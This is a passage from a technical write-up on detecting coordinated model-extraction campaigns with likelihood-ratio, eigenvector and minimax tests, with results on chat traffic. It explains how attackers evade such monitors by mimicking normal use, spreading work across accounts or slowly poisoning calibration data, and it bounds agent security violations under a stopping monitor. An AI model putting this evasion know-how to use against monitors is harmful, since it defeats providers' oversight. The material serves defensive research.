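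The sum of the k highest suspicion scores would be the generalized likelihood ratio for a group of k unknown members if the scores were independent log-likelihood ratios, because the best-fitting group consists of the k highest scores. In tests with ten benign conversations for every attack conversation, the monitor caught between 81.1% and 87.2% of campaigns, with false alarms on 2.35% to 3.09% of benign conversations. A standard monitor caught 75.0% of campaigns, with false alarms on 2.72% of benign conversations. The method depends on the fragments being related and at least slightly suspicious, which may not be true of extraction queries.

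Khilar's detector needs no suspicion scores. It works in four steps:

1. It converts each query to a vector and summarizes the topics of each account's queries. It then adjusts the summary for what was popular in the previous four weeks.
2. It compares every pair of accounts by the cosine of the angle between their adjusted summaries. The cosine is 1 if both accounts differ from normal traffic in the same direction, and about 0 if their differences are unrelated.
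3. It puts the cosines in a matrix, with zeros on the diagonal, and finds the top eigenvector. This is the set of weights on the accounts that gives the greatest total agreement. The accounts that carry half of the weight become the candidate group.
4. It scores the group's queries. The score is high if they concentrate on a broad topic without the near-duplicates that are common in groups of ordinary users.

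The third step can reveal a group even when no pair stands out. If 50 accounts have pairwise cosines of only 0.1, each account has 49 such cosines with the others, and the group on its own produces an eigenvalue of 49 × 0.1 = 4.9. Khilar calls the method hollowed selection because it sets the diagonal to zero. An earlier version kept the diagonal and did not scale the summaries to equal length, so one user with very narrow interests could dominate the eigenvector.

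An eigenvector test avoids searching every group, but it needs a stronger signal. Khilar gives approximate conditions for tests of this kind. With 50 colluders among 10,000 accounts, an exhaustive search needs a signal about 25 times as strong as a test that is given the members, and an eigenvector test needs one about 100 times as strong as that same test.

### Results on real chat traffic

Khilar, an independent researcher, tested these detectors on WildChat conversations in an October 2026 preprint, treating each anonymized internet address as an account. In each test, 50 colluding accounts replaced ordinary ones in a one-week window and together sent about 1,640 queries a week.

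The thresholds were set from the scores of whole past weeks to target a false-alarm rate of 1%. Whole weeks preserve the similarities that deadlines, trends and shared scripts create among ordinary accounts. Building artificial normal weeks by sampling accounts individually would be simpler, but it would remove those similarities. Setting the threshold once from early weeks failed because it raised alarms in 12% of later weeks that contained no campaign.

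Khilar developed the detectors on 24 test weeks, then fixed their design and ran them once on 17 later weeks. The table shows the results for the earlier version, hollowed selection, and a variant that examines up to 20 eigenvectors and keeps the highest score. A detection counts only if the same window raised no alarm without the campaign.

| Traffic added to the window | Earlier version | Hollowed selection | Up to 20 groups |
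|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Campaign of generated maths questions | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same campaign, half natural prompts | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Campaign designed to be hard to detect | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Campaign of random real prompts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless benchmark run from 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Harmless benchmark run from 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

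The false-alarm rates were almost twice the intended 1%, and they are uncertain because all the false alarms came from two or three of the 17 weeks. Testing more windows from the same weeks adds little information, since those windows share much of their traffic. In the development weeks, hollowed selection raised no false alarms in 960 windows, but these came from only 24 separate weeks, so the true rate could have been as high as 12%.

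Detection depended heavily on the campaign's subject. In the development weeks, the earlier version caught 93% of campaigns using generated maths questions, 62% of those using programming tasks, and 1% of those using a broad mixture of instructions. MMD caught 60%, 32% and 1%, despite its much higher false-alarm rate. With thresholds adjusted afterwards so that both tests had exactly 1% false alarms, the earlier version caught 80% of the maths campaigns and MMD caught 58%.

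When a growing campaign was already present in the calibration weeks, the detection rate fell from 98% to 32% for hollowed selection, from 80% to 2% for the earlier version, and from 89% to zero for the 20-group variant. Once more than 1% of past windows contain the campaign, the campaign's own scores determine the threshold.

All of this evidence comes from a single-author preprint that uses consumer chat data, whereas extraction campaigns often use an API. An IP address is only a rough substitute for an account, because several people can share an address and one person can use several. The high detection rates are good evidence that joint tests can find campaigns that account-level tests miss, but a provider should not expect the same rates on its own traffic.

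### Benign coordination

The benchmark runs in the table represent a customer who sends the model a standard set of maths questions to measure its ability. When a run was spread over ten accounts, hollowed selection flagged it as often as it flagged the maths campaign. The detector flags groups of accounts that share an unusual topic, whatever their purpose.

Khilar calls this kind of harmless resemblance benign coordination. It also arises when hundreds of students work on the same homework or a company runs one script from several accounts. To be detected, a campaign has to look more unusual than every harmless group active that week. A tightly coordinated group is weak evidence of an attack if its likelihood ratio is near 1, meaning that such groups are almost as common under p0 as under p1.

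In a simulation with an image classifier, the tests abruptly stopped detecting attacks as ordinary accounts became more coordinated. Each window had 100 accounts, 20 of them colluders. Khilar gave clusters of ten ordinary accounts a shared interest and gradually strengthened it. The tests detected every campaign at low strengths but none at a quarter of the maximum strength. At full strength, the ordinary clusters had concentration scores of 83 to 159, compared with 26 to 30 for the attacks.

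The amount of benign coordination also changes over time. One measure divides the top eigenvalue of the hollowed matrix by its value after shuffling queries between accounts, so a ratio of 1 means no more coordination than chance. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later ones, so a provider would need to keep measuring the ratio on its own logs.

The relay that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot could be harder to detect than any campaign in these experiments. If the forwarded requests follow the same distribution as ordinary customers' requests, a test on queries cannot distinguish them. Khilar did not simulate a relay.

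### When colluders are rare

In the main experiments, colluders made up between 14% and 50% of each window. Fifty colluders on a service with 100,000 accounts would make up 0.05%. To study smaller shares, Khilar combined accounts from different weeks into larger populations and kept the campaign the same size. The results for the earlier version of the detector were:

| Accounts | Share of colluders | Campaigns detected | Detected if the members are known |
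|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |

The last column shows that the campaign's queries stayed distinctive at every population size. The detector failed because it selected the wrong accounts, a likely error when the likelihood ratio has to be computed without knowing which accounts belong to the campaign.

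The 20-group variant found 93% to 100% of unpadded campaigns even in the larger populations, but only with thresholds chosen from the test data, a choice a live service cannot make. With thresholds based on past data, its false-alarm rate in large populations was at least 5%. At colluder shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that kept false alarms near 1% and caught campaigns reliably. Detection could be harder still in practice, because combining different weeks removes much of the coordination between ordinary users present in real traffic.

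A campaign's accounts are much easier to find when some of them are already known. When Khilar started with 30% of a campaign's accounts and added the 50 accounts that agreed with them most closely, the enlarged group contained between 96% and 100% of all colluders, in populations of 2,500 to 10,000. Khilar assumed that the campaign's size was known and again chose the thresholds from the test data. Still, the result suggests that in cases like those the providers describe, investigators could identify the first few accounts by a shared payment method or internet address, then use query monitoring to find the rest by the similarity of their queries.

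## When the attacker chooses the second distribution

An attacker who learns that a provider looks for accounts with similar queries has a reason to make the queries less similar. The Neyman–Pearson lemma assumes that the attack distribution p1 is fixed, but a real attacker can respond to the test by moving p1 towards the normal-use distribution p0, as far as the goal of the attack allows. Detection rates have repeatedly fallen below the published figures in adaptive evaluations, where the attackers know the defence and target it.

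### Detection as a game

The defender picks a test φ with a false-alarm rate of at most α. The attacker picks a distribution q from a set Q of distributions that still achieve the goal. A cautious defender chooses the test that does best against the attacker's best reply, which means maximizing

the minimum, over all q in Q, of Σ φ(x) · q(x).

Statisticians call the result a minimax test.

Suppose a score follows N(0,1) in normal use, and an attack works only if it raises the mean to at least 1. The attacker chooses exactly 1, because a higher mean would make the attack easier to catch. The defender's best test against that choice flags scores above 2.33 and catches 9% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. Neither side can do better by changing its choice alone.

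Sometimes the attacker does best by choosing at random. Suppose an attack must move the mean to either 2 or −2. If the defender uses a one-sided test, the attacker can switch to the side it doesn't test. If the attacker picks each mean with equal probability, the defender's best reply is the two-sided test from the earlier comparison. That test detects 28% of attacks whichever mean the attacker picks, so 28% is the value of the game.

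### Huber's clipped ratio

A running likelihood ratio multiplies one factor per observation, so a single factor close to zero or infinity can outweigh all the others. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, prevented this by clipping each factor to a fixed range:

clipped ratio = max(lower limit, min(upper limit, p1(x)/p0(x))).

Huber replaced each hypothesis with a neighbourhood of distributions. Under H0 the data follow (1 − ε) · p0 + ε · h, where h can be any distribution, and under H1 they follow p1 with the same kind of contamination. With the right limits, the clipped test has the highest guaranteed detection rate among tests whose false-alarm rate stays within a bound throughout the neighbourhood of p0. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robust inference* describes this result as an extension of the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

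The proof uses a least favourable pair, one distribution from each neighbourhood. Any likelihood-ratio test between these two has its highest error rates on them, so if it is good enough for the pair, it is good enough for every other distribution in the neighbourhoods. *Old Bands, New Tracks* (2015) gives the intuition that the two should be "as similar as possible".

The chat service's histograms show where the limits come from. The top bin contains 1% of ordinary requests and 30% of attacks, a ratio of 30. If ε is 1%, the worst-case contamination of ordinary traffic all goes into that bin and raises its share to 1.99%. The worst-case contamination of attack traffic goes into the bottom bin and leaves 29.7% of attacks in the top bin. The top bin's ratio falls to 14.9, and the bottom bin's rises from 0.125 to 0.138. The other three ratios stay the same. If ε is 5%, the upper limit is 6.7,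 and it applies to the top two bins.

Clipping matters more when the ratio has no natural limit. In the bell-curve example, where the log-likelihood ratio is 2s − 2, the formulas for ε = 1% give clipping limits of −2.94 and 2.94. Suppose nine requests in a conversation score 2 and a tenth has a faulty or manipulated score of −8. Without clipping, the nine add 18 to the total and the tenth subtracts 18, which leaves no evidence of an attack. With clipping, the tenth subtracts only 2.94 and the total is about 15.

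Clipping also prevents a single extreme score from raising a false alarm on an ordinary user. Without clipping, a score of 8 adds 14 to the total, which alone passes the threshold of 6.91 that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 0.1%. With clipping, passing the threshold takes at least three such scores. However, clipping slows detection, because an uncontaminated attack request adds 1.59 on average instead of 2, so an alarm takes about a quarter more requests.

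Huber did not explain how to set the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) does so with a version of his test that keeps its guarantee at any stopping time. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) notes that tests of this kind remain valid even if the contamination changes in response to past data.

For single requests the guarantee is much weaker. If a test always flags some value of the signal, all the contamination might fall on that value, so the guaranteed false-alarm rate cannot be lower than ε. A provider that allows for 1% contamination therefore cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on single requests. Huber's test is more useful for evidence that builds up over a conversation or an account.

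It also requires a good estimate of ε. In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) constructed deliberately difficult cases in which a slight underestimate makes the false-alarm and miss rates add up to nearly 100%, however much data the defender collects. In such cases, a slight overestimate can greatly increase the amount of data needed. Contamination that is small compared with the gap between p0 and p1 hardly changes that amount.

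Clipping the likelihood ratio gives the minimax test for Huber's neighbourhoods. These suit an attacker who completely controls a small share of the observations, but they fit less well when the attacker can shift every observation a little. *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2017) describes neighbourhoods based on other measures of distance, for which the minimax test takes a different form.

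### When evasion has a price

A minimax test assumes that the attacker cares only about escaping detection. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019) adds a cost c(q) for each attack distribution q. The attacker picks q and generates n independent observations from it, and the defender then decides whether they came from an attack. The attacker's payoff is the miss rate minus c(q).

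The game always has a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone, although the attacker may have to choose q at random. When the false-alarm rate is fixed, the defender's equilibrium strategy is the Neyman–Pearson test of p0 against the average of the attacker's distributions. So the likelihood ratio is still the right test, but the defender has to work out p1 from the attacker's incentives.

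As the number of observations n grows, the attacker's choice approaches q*, the distribution with the lowest cost to the attacker. With enough observations the defender catches nearly every attack, so the attacker gains almost nothing by choosing a distribution that is harder to detect. When the defender minimizes a weighted sum of the two error rates, that sum shrinks at the same exponential rate as in an ordinary test of p0 against q*.

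This result assumes that q* is unique and that no available attack is closer to normal use than to q*, as measured by relative entropy. Yasodharan and Loiseau give an example where the second assumption fails. Each observation is a 0 or a 1, and ordinary users produce a 1 with probability 0.5. The easiest attack, q*, produces a 1 with probability 0.9, but with more effort the attacker can lower this to 0.6. Attacks with a probability below about 0.73 are closer to normal use than to q*. The error exponent was about 0.032 instead of the predicted 0.111, so the defender needed roughly 3.5 times as many observations for the same error.

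A provider can therefore gain by making well-disguised attacks take more money or effort, even if it cannot detect them any better. To apply the theory, however, the provider has to know how much money or effort each attack takes, and it can usually only guess.

### Preparing for the worst case or estimating the attack

A minimax test can do poorly when the attack is weaker than the worst case. *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani, 2021) compares the minimax test with a generalized likelihood-ratio test, which estimates the attacker's interference from the data. In the paper's setup, the defender must tell apart two equally common classes whose signals have opposite means, and the attacker can shift each signal by a limited amount.

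One of their examples has 20 signals with a standard deviation of 1. Two have means of 1.1 or −1.1, depending on the class, and the other 18 have means of 0.9 or −0.9. The attacker can shift each signal by up to 1, enough to reverse the sign of the 18 weaker means. The minimax test therefore ignores those signals and relies on the other two. Their formulas give these error rates:

| Test | Error with no attack | Error at full attack strength |
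|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood-ratio test | 0.002% | 63% |
| Minimax test | 6% | 44% |

The minimax test has the lowest possible error against the strongest attack, but it makes about 3,000 times as many errors as the ordinary test when there is no attack.

The generalized test finds the best-fitting shift under each hypothesis, subtracts it, and compares what remains. It can use all 20 signals when the attacker does not use the full allowance. In simulations, it performed comparably to the minimax test against full-strength attacks and better against weaker ones. As the number of signals grows, its worst-case performance approaches that of the minimax test.

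The comparison applies only partly to monitoring. The attacker here interferes with both classes, whereas ordinary users of a service disguise nothing. The tests also minimize total errors instead of fixing a low false-alarm rate. The comparison still suggests that a provider expecting attacks of varying strength should not design only for the strongest.

### Attacks that match normal use

If the attacker can reproduce normal use exactly, the choice of test makes no difference. When q(x) = p0(x) for every x,

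detection rate = Σ φ(x) · q(x) = Σ φ(x) · p0(x) = false-alarm rate ≤ α.

Khilar extends this argument to campaigns that resemble only some ordinary users. Suppose a harmless group with exactly the campaign's behaviour appears in one week in ten, independently of everyone else's traffic. A week with the campaign then looks like one of those weeks. If the test flagged more than 10% of those weeks, it would flag more than 1% of all normal weeks, which α = 1% does not allow. The detection rate is therefore at most 1%/10% = 10%.

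The same reasoning appears in steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking files. In 1998 Christian Cachin proposed measuring the security of a hiding scheme by the relative entropy D(p0‖p1), where p0 describes ordinary files and p1 describes files with hidden messages. If it is zero, the scheme is perfectly secure. Otherwise, a test with false-alarm rate α and detection rate r must satisfy

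α · ln(α/r) + (1 − α) · ln((1 − α)/(1 − r)) ≤ D(p0‖p1).

The left side is the relative entropy between the test's yes-or-no outcomes in the two cases, and processing data cannot increase relative entropy. With D(p0‖p1) = 0.01 and α = 1%, the detection rate can be at most 3.1%. Relative entropy adds up over independent observations, so after 100 of them the limit is 65%. An attack that differs only slightly from normal use is therefore hard to detect at first but becomes easier to detect as observations accumulate.

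How well an attacker can match p0 depends partly on what the attacker can see. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples*, Smirnov (2024) considers a long series of readings from N(0,1). The attacker sees the readings first, then moves each one up or down by a fixed amount or leaves it alone. Smirnov calculates the share of readings that the attacker must leave alone for the altered series to be practically indistinguishable from an unaltered one. That share is 0.9% for changes of one standard deviation and 37% for changes of two.

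If the attacker had to choose the changes without seeing the readings, shifting every reading by one standard deviation would double the readings' average square, and any long series would reveal the increase. Seeing the readings lets the attacker avoid this increase, and knowing the defender's test gives almost no further advantage. Defenders should therefore prevent users from accessing a monitor's raw signals where they can.

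An attacker who knows less is weaker in other games too. In *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game* (2022), the attacker corrupts data but may not know which hypothesis is true. If it doesn't, the defender can make fewer errors, because the attacker must corrupt the data in the same way whichever hypothesis is true.

### The least detectable useful attack

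Most attackers cannot copy normal use exactly, because normal use would not get them what they want. Suppose an attacker is trying to extract a model's skill at mathematics. A share p of ordinary queries is useful for this, but the attacker needs a larger share, c. Khilar finds the distribution of queries closest to normal use that meets this requirement.

The relative entropy between the attacker's queries and ordinary ones has two parts. One comes from the unusual share of useful queries, and the other from any differences within the useful and the remaining queries. The second part is zero if the attacker's queries follow the ordinary distribution within each kind. The first part is unavoidable:

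d(c‖p) = c · ln(c/p) + (1 − c) · ln((1 − c)/(1 − p)).

The distribution that is hardest to detect is therefore ordinary traffic with useful queries given more weight. Each useful query multiplies the likelihood ratio by c/p, and each other query multiplies it by (1 − c)/(1 − p).

A sequential test that knows which accounts to watch needs at least about ln(1/α)/d(c‖p) queries on average to detect this traffic. Khilar measured p = 1.48% in a public log of chats. At α = 1% the formula gives:

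| Useful share, c | Relative entropy per query | Average queries before detection | Useful queries beyond the ordinary share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.42 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 42 | 3.6 |
| 3% | 0.0061 | 750 | 11 |
| 2% | 0.00084 | 5,500 | 29 |

The test almost immediately catches an attacker who wants half of their queries to be useful. An attacker who accepts 3% can send about 750 queries before being caught, but those include only about 11 more useful queries than 750 ordinary ones would.

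The last column grows roughly with the square root of the one before it. When c is close to p, d(c‖p) is about (c − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). If the attacker sends n queries with m more useful ones than normal, the total evidence is therefore about m²/(2p(1 − p)n). Keeping it below ln(1/α) requires

m ≤ √(2p(1 − p) · n · ln(1/α)).

This is a square-root law, so sending four times as many queries allows only twice as many extra useful ones. Andrew Ker derived a law of this kind for steganography in 2007, as did Boulat Bash and colleagues for covert communication over noisy channels in 2013. For a campaign that sends 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks, the limit is about 51 extra useful queries, on top of the 291 that ordinary traffic of the same size would contain.

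### What the attacker's needs leave for the defender

Under the square-root law, an attacker who wants useful content has to send a large volume of queries. By the same formula, getting 3,000 useful queries requires sending about 192,000 in total, which takes more than two years at 1,640 a week. Limits on volume, charges per query and checks on new accounts become more effective because the attacker has to send 64 queries for each useful one.

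These figures assume an ideal monitor that is given the exact p and the accounts to watch, and that can recognize a useful query. If the monitor isn't given the accounts, the attacker can hide among customers who ask mostly about mathematics. The limit then applies to accounts instead of queries and grows with the square root of the number of customers. With 100,000 accounts, of which 0.25% belong to such customers, Khilar calculates that about 14 hostile accounts could go undetected for twelve weeks.

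Khilar also measured how much attackers lose by staying hidden. A small model that solved 3.5% of a set of school maths problems gained 10.4 percentage points after training on 3,000 queries from an easily detected campaign. It gained 2.2 points from the least detectable campaign. The most effective campaign that evaded every detector yielded 4.4 points, or 42% of the gain from the easily detected one.

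Hiding did not reduce the attacker's gain when the student model already had the skill. Another small model gained 9.8 points from only 100 maths prompts, apparently because it needed to learn only the format of the answers, and ordinary-looking prompts worked just as well. The evidence that hiding greatly reduces the gain is also thin, since it comes from one student model, one set of 400 problems and two training runs per campaign. Hiding may not limit an attacker who relays real customers' requests, because those requests provide plenty of useful, ordinary-looking queries.

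Singh proves a comparable limit on harm for the mixture monitor that can permanently stop a software agent. No matter how the attacker adapts, even while watching the monitor's score live, the number of security violations above the reference rate grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of tasks. With a reference rate of 20% and α = 1%, the bound is 24 excess violations in 100 tasks and 273 in 10,000.

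If a monitor is designed for a single violation rate, an attacker who stays at a low enough rate can make the excess violations grow in proportion to the number of tasks. In two simulated robot settings with 100 tasks, Singh calculates an excess of about 14 violations in both settings for the mixture monitor, and 35 and 24 for the single-rate monitor. The bound measures the excess from the reference rate, so an attacker can also use any gap between that rate and the true rate in normal use.

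### Contaminating the reference data

An attacker can also leave p1 alone and change the defender's estimate of p0. A provider that updates its reference from recent traffic gives every customer some influence over it. If a share δ of the reference data consists of attacks with distribution p1, and L is the true likelihood ratio, the estimated ratio becomes

L / (1 − δ + δL).

The measured likelihood ratio can never exceed 1/δ, where δ is the contamination rate. With 1% contamination, it stays below 100 however strong the evidence is, and a true ratio of 1,000 is measured as 91. Evidence therefore accumulates more slowly.

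The threshold is more fragile. Suppose the service flags the top 1% of scores in its calibration data, and some of those data are hostile entries that score higher than every ordinary request. As with accidental contamination, the threshold rises. In the bell-curve example, the detection rate changes as follows:

| Hostile share of calibration data | True false-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
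| 0% | 1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 28% |
| 0.9% | 0.1% | 14% |
| 1% | 0% | practically 0% |

An attacker can disable the test by controlling just a share α of the calibration data, where α is the target false-alarm rate. A stricter target makes this easier, because at α = 0.1% one entry in 1,000 is enough.

Sudden contamination might attract attention, so a gradual increase over several rounds of calibration is more dangerous. Security researchers call this a boiling-frog attack, and Benjamin Rubinstein and colleagues studied it in 2009 on detectors of unusual network traffic. Khilar considers it the most serious threat to the campaign detectors because it weakened all of them.

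Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of the reference data, which later traffic cannot alter, beside the updated ones and comparing the thresholds they give. If the frozen data put the threshold at 2.33 and the latest data put it at 2.57, either ordinary use has changed or someone has contaminated the reference. Staff can then check which accounts supplied the new high scores. The frozen copy cannot replace the updated one, because ordinary drift makes it less accurate every month. Any contamination already in the data when the provider saved the copy also remains there. Khilar has not tested how well this defence works.

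A provider can avoid depending on past traffic by randomizing its own actions. Khilar proposes slowing down a suspected group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks, then checking whether other accounts take over the work in those weeks. If the other accounts are unconnected to the group, their traffic would have been the same under any schedule, so the provider can compare the result for the schedule it used with the results that all the other possible schedules would have given. The false-alarm rate depends only on the random draw, so drift and contaminated records cannot change it.

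In simulations, this test caught every campaign that moved its work to other accounts. It also flagged between 82% and 98% of harmless teams that had backup accounts to move their work to. The test slows service for any legitimate customer in the suspected group, and twelve weekly rounds take almost three months.
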